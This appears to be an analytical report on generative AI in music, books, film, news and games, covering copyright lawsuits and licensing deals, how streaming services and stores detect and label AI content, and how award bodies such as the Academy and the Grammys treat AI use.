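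The first appeals ruling on AI training, on 29 September 2026, went against the developer. Ross Intelligence had built a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw. Its contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos, taking many of the questions from Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law. Writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) held that this was not fair use, because Ross used the headnotes for a very similar purpose and meant to compete directly. The court did not rule on generative AI, since Ross's tool only returned passages from existing judgments. Copyright lawyers expect owners to test the reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

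The part of the Third Circuit's ruling most likely to influence other courts concerns licences. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, quotes the court's finding that the market for headnotes as training text "is rapidly developing", which counted against Ross. Alsup and Chhabria had both refused to count lost training fees as harm, reasoning that the argument is circular because an owner can claim a lost fee for any use. If other courts side with the Third Circuit, each licence a label or publisher signs becomes evidence against developers without one. Owners would then have a reason to sell some licences cheaply.

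Technology companies regard this as a misuse of copyright. In *AI and Copyrights* (2026), CCIA, an industry association, argues on the developers' side that fair use exists to promote progress and that theories about lost licences and diluted markets protect incumbents. CCIA has made that argument to the New York court hearing newspapers' and authors' claims against OpenAI. The Third Circuit's decision does not bind that court.

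No ruling since September has settled the question for generative AI. In music publishers' case against Anthropic over song lyrics, the judge seemed open to the company's fair use defence at an October hearing (Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*), but by the end of the month she was calling its arguments "slippery" (Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). In November a California judge dismissed publishers' claims over more than 20,000 other songs but let them try again (Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*).

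### Music: three companies control most recordings

Universal, Sony and Warner, the three major record labels, sued Suno and Udio in June 2024. Both services generate whole songs, including vocals, from a text prompt. The labels alleged that each had trained on their recordings without permission, and asked for up to $150,000 per recording, the most that American law allows for deliberate infringement. *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (PayAuthors, 2026) describes a filing in which Suno admits that it built its models from millions of recordings and took training audio from YouTube, and pleads fair use.

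Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, sixteen months after suing, and Warner settled with both services in November. By then all three labels had also licensed Klay, a start-up that had sought permission before launching.

Under the settlements, Udio agreed to become a closed service, where subscribers can generate and remix music but can't take it elsewhere. It switched off downloads at once, then gave angry users 48 hours to retrieve their songs. Suno's deal with Warner limits downloads to paying users, who get a monthly allowance and can buy more. Free users can play and share songs. Suno also promised to replace its existing models with licensed ones in 2026. Artists and songwriters choose whether the services may use their names, voices and compositions in new music.

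These terms matter most to professionals. Someone who makes songs for friends loses little if the songs stay on Udio's site, but a producer who wants a generated string part inside another recording needs the file. The labels presumably worried that generated tracks would compete with their own on streaming services. Download limits address that worry, but they also make the licensed tool less useful for making records than the unlicensed one was.

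The labels could move quickly because artists usually sign their recordings over to them, so one signature can license a catalogue, and three signatures cover around two-thirds of the market. Voices and names are harder to license, which is one reason for the opt-in. The labels also didn't have to decide in advance how musicians would share the money, and that dispute came later. Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026) reports that the American Federation of Musicians sued the two labels that had settled.

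Having few owners does not guarantee a deal, though. Universal and Sony are still suing Suno, and in September 2026 they filed a second suit over 60,202 more recordings. *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (Campbell, 2026) reports their argument that Suno found a roundabout way to train its new v6 models on unlicensed music. The original case now covers 560 recordings, which would come to $84 million at the statutory maximum of $150,000 each. At the same rate, the second list would come to about $9 billion, several times the $2.45 billion at which investors valued Suno in November 2025. At the statutory minimum of $750, it would cost Suno only $45 million. Few juries award the maximum, but the range explains why the labels wanted a longer list and why Suno wants the second case paused.

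Sony has also filed a second New York suit against an AI music generator, according to Law360's *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator*. The target is almost certainly Udio, the defendant in the first New York case.

Motions that could decide the labels' first case against Suno are not due until 22 June 2027, three years after the labels sued, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). Suno has been free to sell subscriptions since the suit began.

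### Books: a price for piracy and a price for consent

Anthropic downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites, and later bought printed books in bulk, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages. The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other writers sued in 2024. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge Alsup ruled that scanning a purchased book was fair use because it only replaced a paper copy with a digital one, and that training on it was also fair use. He ruled that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not fair use. The headline of Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) makes the same distinction.

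That left a trial over the piracy. Anthropic's potential liability was more than $1 trillion, at $150,000 for each of seven million books. Bloomberg Law's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025) gives that liability as the reason the company settled for $1.5 billion. The settlement covers only about 482,000 works, partly because owners had to have registered their copyright in time. It pays roughly $3,100 per title before legal fees, and authors and trade publishers generally split the money equally. Mills reports that the court gave final approval in July 2026 and that Anthropic had to destroy the pirated files. The company got no licence for future training.

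The $3,100 per title doesn't show what training data is worth, because Anthropic paid it to settle piracy claims. Under Judge Alsup's reasoning, a developer can buy a used paperback for perhaps $10, scan it and train on it without permission. Paperbacks of all 482,000 titles would have cost about $5 million, plus the scanning. Alsup's ruling doesn't bind other judges, but it gives developers an alternative to a publisher's licence.

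HarperCollins had already set a higher price. In November 2024 it confirmed that it was licensing selected nonfiction titles to an AI company, which press reports identified as Microsoft. Authors would get $2,500 per title for a three-year licence, and HarperCollins would keep the same amount. Each author had to agree, because book contracts typically give the publisher only the rights they list, such as paperback or audio, and older ones didn't mention AI training. The publisher therefore had to write to its authors one at a time.

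Academic publishing shows how much that consent matters. In May 2024 Informa, which owns Taylor & Francis, announced a deal giving Microsoft access to its content for an initial payment of more than $10 million. Many Taylor & Francis authors learned of the deal from the news. Academics commonly transfer their copyright to the publisher, so Informa could sign without their consent. Microsoft was reportedly the buyer in both cases, so its caution is unlikely to explain the difference.

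### Film: the studios sue over pictures

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, an image generator, in June 2025, and Warner followed in September. The studios also sued MiniMax, a Chinese company that had advertised its video tool as "a Hollywood studio in your pocket". All the complaints mention training, but they concentrate on users' ability to generate, for example, convincing images of Darth Vader. This focus weakens the defence that worked for Anthropic and Meta, because a picture of Darth Vader closely resembles the works in the training set. But because outputs vary, the studios may have to prove each infringement separately, which Bloomberg Law notes could make very large awards harder to win.

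Midjourney answered that it can't police tens of millions of users and that the studios use generative AI themselves, and it demanded their internal documents about that use. *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (Tushnet, 2026) describes the limited disclosure that the judge ordered on 15 June 2026. The studios must produce documents about generative AI images and video that are intended for consumers and feature the characters in the case, including any training data for such tools. They can keep their other AI work private. They also don't have to reveal the prompts they tried on Midjourney and left out of the complaint. Tushnet, a copyright scholar, thinks this will make it harder to establish how easily the tool produces infringing images.

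The order is fairly convenient for studios that use AI themselves. Concept sketches stay confidential, but Warner may have to disclose an AI-generated shot of Superman in a finished film to the company it is suing. If the judge had made every internal experiment a liability in court, studio lawyers would have had good reason to stop them.

Midjourney asked the court to review the order on 29 June. It argued that if the studios train models on other people's work, their conduct is evidence that the industry considers the practice fair (Grant, 2026, *Midjourney strikes back*). In July, Midjourney sought judgment on the claim that it is liable for copying by its users (MLex, 2026, *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims*).

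### Disney, OpenAI and the end of Sora

Disney was willing to license the same kind of use it was suing over. On 11 December 2025 it announced a three-year agreement with OpenAI that would let people put more than 200 characters from Disney, Pixar, Marvel and *Star Wars* into short videos made with Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Disney+ would stream a selection of the videos, and Disney would use OpenAI's tools in its own business. The licence excluded actors' faces and voices, most of which Disney doesn't own and which the actors' union protects.

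Disney also planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. Instead of a cash licence fee, it was to receive stock warrants (rights to buy shares at a set price), according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026). Warrants gain value if the company's shares rise, so Disney's payment for its characters would have depended on OpenAI's success.

On 24 March 2026, six months after launching the Sora app, OpenAI said it would close it, and the two companies began to wind down their partnership. *Michael Traube Discusses Industry Implications After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown*, from the law firm Hughes Hubbard, reports that they had never finalised the deal and no money had changed hands. Sora's downloads had fallen by about 66% between November and February, and the app had earned at most $2.1 million in its lifetime. Generating video is expensive, and OpenAI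 was concentrating on tools for work.

Traube, a lawyer at the firm, suspects that the talks may already have been in trouble, partly because Disney was absent from OpenAI's most recent funding round. Difficult terms may therefore have played some part. Even so, Disney, whose lawyers are perhaps the most protective in Hollywood, had publicly agreed to let users animate Mickey Mouse, and OpenAI then withdrew the product. A history of media AI that covered only copyright owners' objections would miss this. Users had also begun to leave the app before any licensed characters arrived, which suggests weak demand, although the characters might have brought some of them back.

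### News: suing one developer and selling to another

News publishers own what their staff write, so they can license it without asking each reporter. The Associated Press signed with OpenAI in July 2023, and Axel Springer, the *Financial Times* and News Corp followed within a year. News Corp's deal was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, then licensed its articles to Amazon in May 2025. A group of Canadian publishers sued Anthropic in October 2026, alleging that it had bypassed technical barriers on their websites and copied their articles (Mills).

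The *Times* also approved several AI tools for its newsroom in February 2025, while its suit was under way. Suing over copyright and using AI tools are separate decisions, and the company's lawyers saw no need to forbid the tools because of the suit.

### What each signature buys

The cost of negotiating licences depends more on how many people must agree than on how many works are covered, because each licence's cost is spread across its works. For example, if a deal with a label took a year and $5 million in legal fees but covered a million recordings, the fees would come to $5 per recording. A deal with a single author might cost only $500 to arrange, which would add a tenth to HarperCollins's $5,000 fee. But if the book were worth $200 to the developer, there would be no deal, because arranging it would cost more than the book was worth.

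| Material | Who has to agree | Early large licence | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings | Three labels for around two-thirds of the market | Universal and Udio, October 2025 | Closed service, artists opt in |
| Trade books | Usually each author | HarperCollins, November 2024 | Selected titles, three years, authors opt in |
| Academic work | The publisher | Informa and Microsoft, May 2024 | Authors mostly not asked |
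| Film characters | One studio | Disney and OpenAI, December 2025, never finalised | No actors' faces or voices |
| News | The publisher, for staff articles | Associated Press and OpenAI, July 2023 | Vary by publisher |

A company that owns many works can license them quickly and dictate conditions, since a music service can't simply replace Universal. Scattered owners such as novelists get slower deals and have less influence over how the tools work, because a developer can replace almost any one of them. Writers under studio contracts are a partial exception, since their union has won a right to notice of some training licences, though not a set price for them.

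Class actions let a few copyright owners bargain on behalf of many scattered ones. In the Bartz case, three writers sued Anthropic and about a year later reached a settlement covering hundreds of thousands of books. But they had leverage only because Anthropic had used pirated copies, and the settlement gave authors no say over later models.

### Delay or clearance?

Ross is the clearest evidence that lawsuits hold AI back. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) reports that Ross shut its platform in 2021, citing the cost of the litigation. That was four years before any judge ruled on its fair use defence, and a start-up could have run out of money by then whether its case was weak or strong. Larger suppliers kept going. Anthropic raised $13 billion in the same week that it disclosed the size of its settlement, and Suno raised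 $250 million while Universal and Sony were still suing it. The suits probably deprived the industry of some small suppliers that would have made specialised tools, though companies that never started can't be counted.

Delay is harder to find among the people who use the tools. Copyright owners sued AI developers but rarely the developers' customers, such as studios, newspapers and musicians, and business customers often had an indemnity. Netflix's partners and American press offices took up generative AI widely while fair use was unresolved. If fear of lawsuits over training had greatly slowed adoption, we would expect these buyers to have waited for a ruling. Some cautious firms surely did, and small British companies asked for clearer guidance on intellectual property, but their questions covered several legal problems.

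Settlements did not make AI fully safe to buy, because a licence removes the legal risk only for the works it covers. Someone who uses Suno under its Warner deal is still relying on a service that Universal and Sony say is unlawful, and the Bartz settlement does not protect a Claude user from a composer's claim. Adobe reassured cautious buyers earlier and more completely by training its image generator mainly on stock pictures it had rights to.

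The timing also gives this view little support. In June 2026, seven months after the main music settlements, British firms in music, performing and visual arts still lagged well behind other creative sectors in using AI. This group includes theatres and galleries, which have no use for a song generator, and seven months is a short time. Still, music had the most comprehensive licences of any media industry, and they hadn't yet led to a visible rush to use AI among established firms.

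The licences seem to have changed the kind of AI that musicians can get. Before October 2025, Udio gave its users songs they could put in a film or sell. Under its licence, it instead offers a place to play with music. Suno falls somewhere between these two approaches, and its promised licensed models didn't satisfy the labels that had stayed in court. Copyright enforcement may therefore have reduced what the tools could do for professional producers at about the time the tools became good enough to use.

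The Suno ruling, due in the second half of 2027 at the earliest, should show how much the labels' terms depend on the threat of a lawsuit. If Suno wins on fair use and drops its download limits as soon as its contract allows, the limits came from legal risk. If it keeps them, they may suit Suno too, since it benefits more when people listen on its site than when they download files.

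## What do shops and streaming services accept, label and remove?

Someone who downloads a song from Suno can pay a distributor a small fee and have it on the main streaming services within days, without an editor hearing it. Selling a book in Amazon's Kindle store or a game on Steam, the largest shop for PC games, is almost as easy. These are open channels, where anyone who accepts the terms can upload. In a closed channel, such as Netflix or a traditional publisher, an editor or buyer chooses each work before the public sees it. A large volume of AI-made work has entered the open channels since 2023, but people consume relatively little of it, partly because the companies that run these channels decide what to recommend and what to pay for.

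### Uploads to Deezer

Deezer, a French music streaming service, publishes the most useful figures because it runs its own detector on the tracks it receives. The detector looks for traces, usually inaudible, that song generators leave in the audio. According to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), the detector misses about 2 in 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. Deezer sells the detector to other companies, which gives it a reason to stress the detector's accuracy and the size of the problem. Deezer's count covers fully generated tracks, so it should exclude a song by a singer who used AI for a backing part.

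The daily counts for 2025 below come from Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer*, and the early percentages come from The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026). The spring 2026 figures come from Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026). Dividing the number of AI tracks by their share of uploads gives the total, and subtracting the AI tracks from that total gives the number of other tracks.

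| Month | AI tracks a day | Share of uploads | Implied other tracks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | 10% | 90,000 |
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | 91,000 |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | 97,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | About 50% | About 90,000 |

AI uploads rose ninefold while other uploads barely changed, so generated music has added to human music instead of replacing it, at least in the number of tracks. Better detection can't explain this, because it would only move tracks from the last column to the second, and total uploads rose by about 80,000 a day. The Next Web reported that over half of June's uploads were AI-generated, but Deezer's notes give the share as more than 50% "on peak days", so the monthly average was probably a little lower.

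### How often people play an AI track

AI tracks make up half of uploads to Deezer but only 1 to 3% of streams. The two shares can't be used to compare the average plays of AI and human tracks, because the uploads are one day's deliveries, while the streams cover the whole catalogue, including decades of songs that people already know. Any new song would look unpopular by that comparison, whether or not it was made with AI.

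A fairer comparison sets new AI tracks against new human ones. Let *a* be the AI share of all streams, *n* the share of all streams that go to tracks uploaded since January 2025, and *u* the AI share of those uploads. If nearly all AI tracks are that recent, the plays of an average AI track relative to a new human one are

(*a* / *u*) ÷ ((*n* − *a*) / (1 − *u*)).

Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) reports 42 million AI tracks detected between January 2025 and August 2026. Other tracks arrived at about 94,000 a day, or some 57 million over the same period, so AI's share of new tracks, *u*, is roughly 40%. Deezer doesn't publish new music's share of listening, *n*, but 25% is a reasonable guess, because the data company Luminate puts music less than 18 months old at about a quarter of American listening. With AI's share of listening, *a*, at 2%, an average AI track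 gets about an eighth of the plays of a new human track.

Deezer classed up to 85% of streams on AI tracks in 2025 as fraudulent, meaning that bots or paid accounts played the tracks to collect royalties, compared with 8% across the catalogue. Excluding fraudulent plays, AI tracks account for 0.3% of all streams and new human tracks for about 21.5%.

| Comparison | Plays of an average human track for each play of an average AI track |
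|---|---|
| One day's uploads against all listening | 49 |
| New AI tracks against new human tracks | 8 |
| New tracks only, without fraudulent plays | 48 |

The top and bottom figures match by coincidence, since the error from counting old songs is about as large as the error from counting bots. If new music gets 15% of streams instead of 25%, the bottom figure falls to 27, and at 40% it rises to 79.

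These ratios don't measure how much people like AI music. Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, and attributes the low listening to this. Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026) reports that The Velvet Sundown, an AI project posing as a band, had millions of streams within weeks in 2025, when its songs appeared in Spotify's personalised playlists.

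The playlists people bring to Deezer from other services offer a check, since those services mostly didn't screen AI tracks as Deezer does. Deezer (2026) found at least one fully generated track in the playlists of 57% of the 53,000 people who joined in October, while 74% of streaming users in a separate survey thought they had none. The 57% is compatible with very little listening to AI music. If each newcomer brought 500 tracks and AI tracks were scattered at random, one AI track in every 600 would be enough to produce it. The true share of AI tracks is probably higher, because fans of AI music will have many such tracks and most other people none.

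### What the music services allow

Spotify's rules depend more on who is behind a track and how they promote it than on how they made it. Musicians may upload and earn money from tracks made with outside AI tools (Tubefilter, 2026). Artists can say how they used AI through "AI Credits", which rely on their honesty. Spotify itself, however, puts a badge on "AI Personas", profiles with no real person behind them, and by default keeps them out of recommendations. A human singer who generates every note with AI would therefore seem to avoid the badge. Fortune (2026) quotes the company's reasoning that it can determine whether a profile represents a human, whereas artists use AI in many different ways.

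Paul (2026), in *Spotify Removes 75 Million Songs Identified as ‘AI-Generated Slop or Spam’*, reports that Spotify has removed 75 million tracks and filtered another 50 million out of recommendations. Spotify's category includes duplicates and artificially short tracks, which spammers were uploading long before they had song generators, so neither number is a count of AI music. Spotify had already given the 75 million figure in September 2025.

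Other services base their rules on the music itself. Tidal labels tracks that are almost wholly AI-generated and pays nothing for them. In January 2026 Bandcamp, where fans buy albums directly from musicians, banned music that AI made wholly or in substantial part. It relies partly on users to report such music. Since 2024 YouTube has required uploaders to disclose realistic synthetic scenes and people, but not scripts written with a chatbot or obviously unreal cartoons. It also denies advertising money to mass-produced, repetitive videos, whether people or AI made them. McNeal (2026) noted in October 2026, in *Spotify’s war on AI slop has already wiped tens of millions*, that YouTube Music had recently added AI labels too.

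### Steam asks, Epic doesn't

In 2023 Valve, the company that owns Steam, turned away some games with generated art because their developers could not show that they had the rights to it. In January 2024 it began to accept most such games if the developer described the AI content in a form, and it shows the description to shoppers. The form covers content generated during development separately from content that the game generates as people play. For the second kind, developers must also explain how they prevent illegal output. Valve revised the form in January 2026 so that developers no longer need to report tools that only make their work more efficient, such as coding assistants, but they must report generated content that players see or hear, including in marketing.

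By July 2025 the analytics firm Totally Human Media had found disclosures of generative AI use on 7,818 Steam games. These were about 7% of all games on Steam, but around a fifth of the games released that year carried a disclosure. As in Deezer's figures, the overall share is lower because most of the catalogue is older than the tools. The count doesn't measure how much generative AI each game uses. Some developers surely leave the form blank, and after the 2026 revision a later fall in disclosures might reflect the new form instead of a change in practice.

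Tim Sweeney, the chief executive of Epic Games, which runs a rival shop, argued in November 2025 that AI labels make no sense for game stores because nearly all future games will involve AI. A label on every game would be useless to shoppers, and Valve's revision partly addresses this by leaving out the uses most likely to become universal. Epic also has a commercial reason to dislike the label, because it makes the Unreal Engine, which many studios use to build games, and has been adding AI features to its tools.

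### Amazon's flood of books

Amazon requires self-publishing authors to declare text, images or translations that AI created, even if the author edited them heavily. Authors needn't declare AI help with work they wrote themselves, and Amazon doesn't show buyers the declarations. In September 2023 it also limited authors to three new titles a day, though Krass's *AI-Assisted Writing* gives the maximum as ten a week. Neither limit does much to reduce the total number of books. About 7,000 accounts publishing ten a week could supply 300,000 books a month. Coral Hart, who published 200 AI-written romance novels in a year under 21 pen names, averaged only about four a week.

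In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) counted the new English-language ebooks in Amazon's search results for every month from 2020 to 2025. The number held at about 100,000 a month until mid-2022 and passed 300,000 in late 2025. For travel ebooks, the annual peak rose ninefold.

They ran Pangram, the text detector that researchers also used on newspapers, on 1,000-word previews of 48,193 books, and counted a book as AI unless Pangram rated the preview fully human. The AI share was near zero through 2022, then rose to 30% in 2023 and 45% in 2024, and passed 60% during 2025. Holloway, in *Economist Graph Shows AI-Generated Books Now Match Human Output*, notes that self-publishers have debated the reliance on a detector. But the release counts, which don't depend on a detector, imply a similar share. If AI accounted for all the growth from 100,000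 to 300,000, its share would be 67%. Human-written books, like human-made tracks on Deezer, have held roughly steady.

Reimers and Waldfogel judge a book's quality by its use, with its number of ratings as a stand-in for sales. Because older books have had longer to collect ratings, they checked the counts in February and again in April 2026, worked out how ratings grow with a book's age, and estimated how many each book would have six years after release. AI books got 61% fewer ratings than human books from the same category and month.

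The average book got worse, but readers had three times as many to choose from, so there could be more good books even if each one was a little less likely to be good. In categories that grew faster, the 200 most-used new books each month were no better than before, but books further down the ranking were better than those that used to hold the same places. Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that AI books raised consumer surplus, the value readers get beyond what they pay, by about 7% in 2025. Their January version, written before they used the detector, suggested a long-run gain of a quarter to a half. The newest version, retitled *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, claims only a modest gain. These estimates deserve some caution because they have changed so much in a few months.

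Most of the gap between AI and human books exists because inexperienced authors, and those whose earlier books sold poorly, are more likely to use AI tools. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, just over a third of the gap remained. The gap also narrowed between 2023 and 2025.

It is less clear whether the flood hurts other writers. Reimers and Waldfogel found that authors who were active before ChatGPT have increased their releases. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026), by Paramveer Dhillon of the University of Michigan and colleagues, examines sales instead, using the full text of 14,419 self-published genre novels. Krass reports that books with more than a quarter AI text made up 20% of titles and 12% of copies sold, so each sold a little over half as many copies as the average for the rest. These books took top sales ranks from human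 books, most of all in genres where many titles are on Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's reading subscription. The two studies are compatible, since an author can publish more books and earn less from each. Dhillon and colleagues also found that the catalogue of books released since January 2023 had grown 38-fold by March 2026, while quarterly sales grew sevenfold. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because a running total that starts near zero would have grown 13-fold over those 13 quarters even at a constant rate of releases.

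Outside Amazon, there is no sign of a surge in new books. Publishers usually obtain an ISBN, the standard book number, for each edition, and Reimers and Waldfogel note that the number issued fell from 2.74 million in 2023 to 2.37 million in 2024. American copyright registrations for text hardly changed between 2020 and 2024. This doesn't prove that publishers avoid AI. Their lists have a fixed number of places, which cheaper writing doesn't increase, so an editor could use AI on every book without publishing more of them.

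### What the gatekeepers stand to gain

A streaming service normally pays out a set share of its revenue, divided according to plays. A fake play therefore takes money from other musicians but does not directly cost the service anything, as WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, explains. On Deezer's figures, if nobody had caught the fraud in 2025, fraudsters would have received about €8 of every €100 in royalties. AI tracks would have accounted for €1.70 of that if they had 2% of streams, and no more than €2.55 at 3%. Most streaming fraud evidently still uses tracks that the detector does not flag.

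Generated music makes fraud easier to hide, because a million fake plays look suspicious on one unknown song but not when spread across 10,000 songs. In 2024, American prosecutors charged a musician, Michael Smith, with collecting more than $10 million in this way. Spotify pays recording royalties only on tracks that reach 1,000 streams in a year, which makes the method more laborious but also denies payment to many honest beginners.

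Services act against the fraud mainly to avoid losing the record labels, whose catalogues they need, and subscribers who dislike clutter. Storage is a minor concern, since keeping one copy of Deezer's 42 million AI tracks would cost around $300,000 a year at 30 megabytes a track and two cents per gigabyte a month. Deezer announced in July 2026 that it would delete AI tracks used for fraud and those that nobody had streamed for six months. The storage savings are probably less important than tidier search results and less work screening the catalogue.

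The same companies also sell or promote AI. ROMBO Magazine's *Spotify Cut 50 Million AI Tracks From Recommendations* (2026) points out that Spotify was expanding its own AI products at the same time. YouTube lets users make short videos with a generator from its owner, Google. The conflict is plainest at Audible, Amazon's audiobook company. Its production marketplace, ACX, requires a human narrator unless Audible authorises an exception, yet Amazon offers self-publishing authors a synthetic "Virtual Voice", and in 2025 Audible began offering publishers more than 100 AI voices. Audible can defend this as quality control, and it does label the narration, but authors who want synthetic narration mostly have to use Amazon's.

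### Do labels slow production or only sort it?

Deezer began labelling AI albums in June 2025, and daily AI uploads have since risen from more than 20,000 to 90,000. This increase is only weak evidence that labels don't work, because distributors deliver the same file to many services. Someone who uploads a song for Spotify's much larger audience loses nothing if Deezer labels it, so no rule at Deezer or Tidal alone could change how much AI music people make.

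Before 2024, developers who used generated art risked having their games rejected by Steam. Since then, they have been able to sell those games by filling in a disclosure form. About 1,000 games carried a disclosure in the spring of 2024, and nearly eight times as many did 15 months later. Better tools must account for part of the rise, but allowing games with a label instead of rejecting them will tend to increase production, even if the label puts off some buyers.

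Readers never see the answers on Amazon's form, so it can't help them tell AI books from human ones. AI books still get far fewer ratings, so readers, reviews and search rankings must be separating the two without it. This suggests that AI tracks would also get fewer genuine plays than human ones even if Deezer stopped holding them back, though probably not 48 times fewer.

Open channels also apply labels late. Netflix's partners need approval before they spend money on a generated character, whereas a songwriter gets Spotify's badge only after finishing the song. The badge can discourage the next song if its maker expects to lose listeners, but someone who made the song in five minutes can try again with little effort. Payment rules should have more effect on people who upload for money. If Spotify followed Tidal and stopped paying for wholly generated music, AI uploads to Deezer should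 also fall, since the same distributors supply both. If they didn't, most uploaders would have motives other than royalties, and neither labels nor payment rules would do much to stop them.

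## Why do awards and audiences penalise AI use?

Penalties for using AI do the most harm to people with a reputation to lose, and most of these penalties come from juries, publishers, colleagues and fans. Novelists, directors and established studios rely on their reputations to get work, so they can't start again under another name as easily as an anonymous uploader who loses listeners because of an AI badge.

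### How a prize turns into money

The prospect of an Oscar affects a film's budget long before the ceremony. Well-known actors often accept much less than their usual fee for a part that might win them an award, and their names help the producer sell distribution rights before filming starts. A nomination later brings the film more viewers and its makers better-paid work.

Suppose a star who usually charges $4 million would take $1 million for a promising part, and the producer could save $150,000 by having a chatbot write the script. A generated script can't win a writing Oscar, and it may put off the star. Replacing the star with someone equally famous would cost another $3 million, so the saving isn't worth it if the chance of losing the star is above 5%.

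This pressure also affects films that no union contract covers. The director of a film made in Romania with a non-union crew, for example, may still hope for an Oscar. It has little effect on most horror films or phone dramas, whose makers don't expect prizes, so award rules matter most for a fairly small number of ambitious films.

### The Academy moves from neutrality to conditions

AI became an Oscar controversy in early 2025. *Most mainstream films already use AI* (Binns and Thomas, 2026) mentions altered voices in *The Brutalist* and voice cloning in *Emilia Pérez*. Voters don't seem to have minded much. Adrien Brody won best actor for *The Brutalist*, whose makers had used AI to refine some of his Hungarian pronunciation, and *Emilia Pérez* won two Oscars.

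The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences' *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 98th Oscars* (2025) followed that April with a rule that generative AI and other digital tools "neither help nor harm the chances of achieving a nomination". The Academy told voters to consider how far a human was "at the heart of the creative authorship". It also banned members and campaigners from publicly disparaging the techniques used in any film, so they can't openly attack a rival for using AI. According to Rottenberg's *Oscars tighten AI rules, emphasizing human authorship*, the Academy did not require filmmakers to disclose their use of AI.

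On 1 May 2026, the Academy added firmer conditions on AI use in *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* (2026). Acting awards are now open only to roles "demonstrably performed by humans with their consent", and screenplays must be human-authored. In other categories, AI use still neither helps nor harms a film's chances, according to UNB's *Oscars body sets AI rules, expands international film eligibility for 2027 awards*.

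Under these conditions, the synthetic actress Tilly Norwood can't win, as NPR's *Academy announces major overhaul to rules* points out. Software made Tom Hanks look younger in *Here*, but he gave a human performance and would presumably qualify. Binns and Thomas describe *As Deep as the Grave*, a forthcoming film with an AI-generated likeness of Val Kilmer, who died in 2025. That role would not be eligible even with consent, because Kilmer did not perform it.

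Reports differ on what proof the Academy demands. The Next Web's *The Academy has not banned AI from the Oscars* reports that producers must sign an "Affidavit of Human Origin" and risk disqualification if it is false. The affidavit is doubtful because neither the Academy's own announcement nor Rottenberg mentions it. In the announcement, the Academy only reserves the right to request more information about a film's AI use and human authorship. techyes' *organization behind the Oscars says that only humans can get acting awards* quotes the rule as applying if "questions arise". If the Academy relies on asking questions, a producer who keeps quiet about using AI will face no check unless somebody raises a suspicion.

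The first real test was *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, a science fiction film with entirely AI-generated images. Its director, Zack London, is better known as the YouTuber Gossip Goblin. Fable Studio, which made the film, planned billboards and advance screenings for Academy members, according to Cartoon Contender's *Gods Don’t Give Gifts* (2026). Even an AI studio therefore thought the prestige was worth paying for.

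The film is not among the 38 titles in the Academy's *99th Academy Awards Eligible for Consideration in the Animated Feature Film Category* (2026). *An Ai-generated movie has been excluded from the Oscar race* (El Khyat, 2026) reports that the Academy's definition of animation stresses human involvement in creating movement and bringing characters to life, and that the committee decided the film did not meet it. The producer, Edward Saatchi, plans to appeal, arguing that AI was a creative tool and did not completely replace people. Between 30 and 35 people worked on the film, including voice actors and a composer, and IBTimes UK's *First Fully AI Film Hits US Cinemas* (2026) describes 60-hour weeks.

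The Academy had applied similar reasoning before generative AI, when it decided that motion capture alone did not count as animation. It is difficult to be neutral about tools in a category that rewards the work the tool does. The film's makers also submitted it for best director, adapted screenplay and visual effects, and the animation decision doesn't automatically exclude it from those. Its chances in animation were probably small anyway, with five nominations for 38 films, and the dispute may have brought it more attention than a place on the list would have.

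Festivals can be stricter than the Academy. A short film can qualify for the Oscars by winning at an approved festival. One such festival, the animation festival Chilemonos, has added AI restrictions for 2027, according to Indie Shorts Mag's *CHILEMONOS 2027 Opens Free Oscar-Qualifying Animation Entries With New AI Restrictions* (2026). If other festivals do the same, AI-made shorts could lose this route to an Oscar even if the Academy's rules don't change.

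### Other prizes draw the line elsewhere

The Grammys adopted a human-authorship rule in June 2023. A person must have made a meaningful contribution to whatever the category rewards, so a song with an AI lead vocal can compete for songwriting but not for vocal performance. The Beatles' "Now and Then" won a Grammy in February 2025 after engineers used machine learning to extract John Lennon's voice from an old demo tape and clean it up, without generating new singing.

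Literary prizes have reached very different decisions. Rie Kudan kept the Akutagawa Prize, a leading Japanese award for new writers, after saying in January 2024 that about 5% of her novel came word for word from ChatGPT. A chatbot features in the story, which gave readers a reason for the borrowed text. But in November 2025 the organisers of New Zealand's Ockham book awards ruled out two books because designers had used AI on the covers, even though the authors had written the books themselves.

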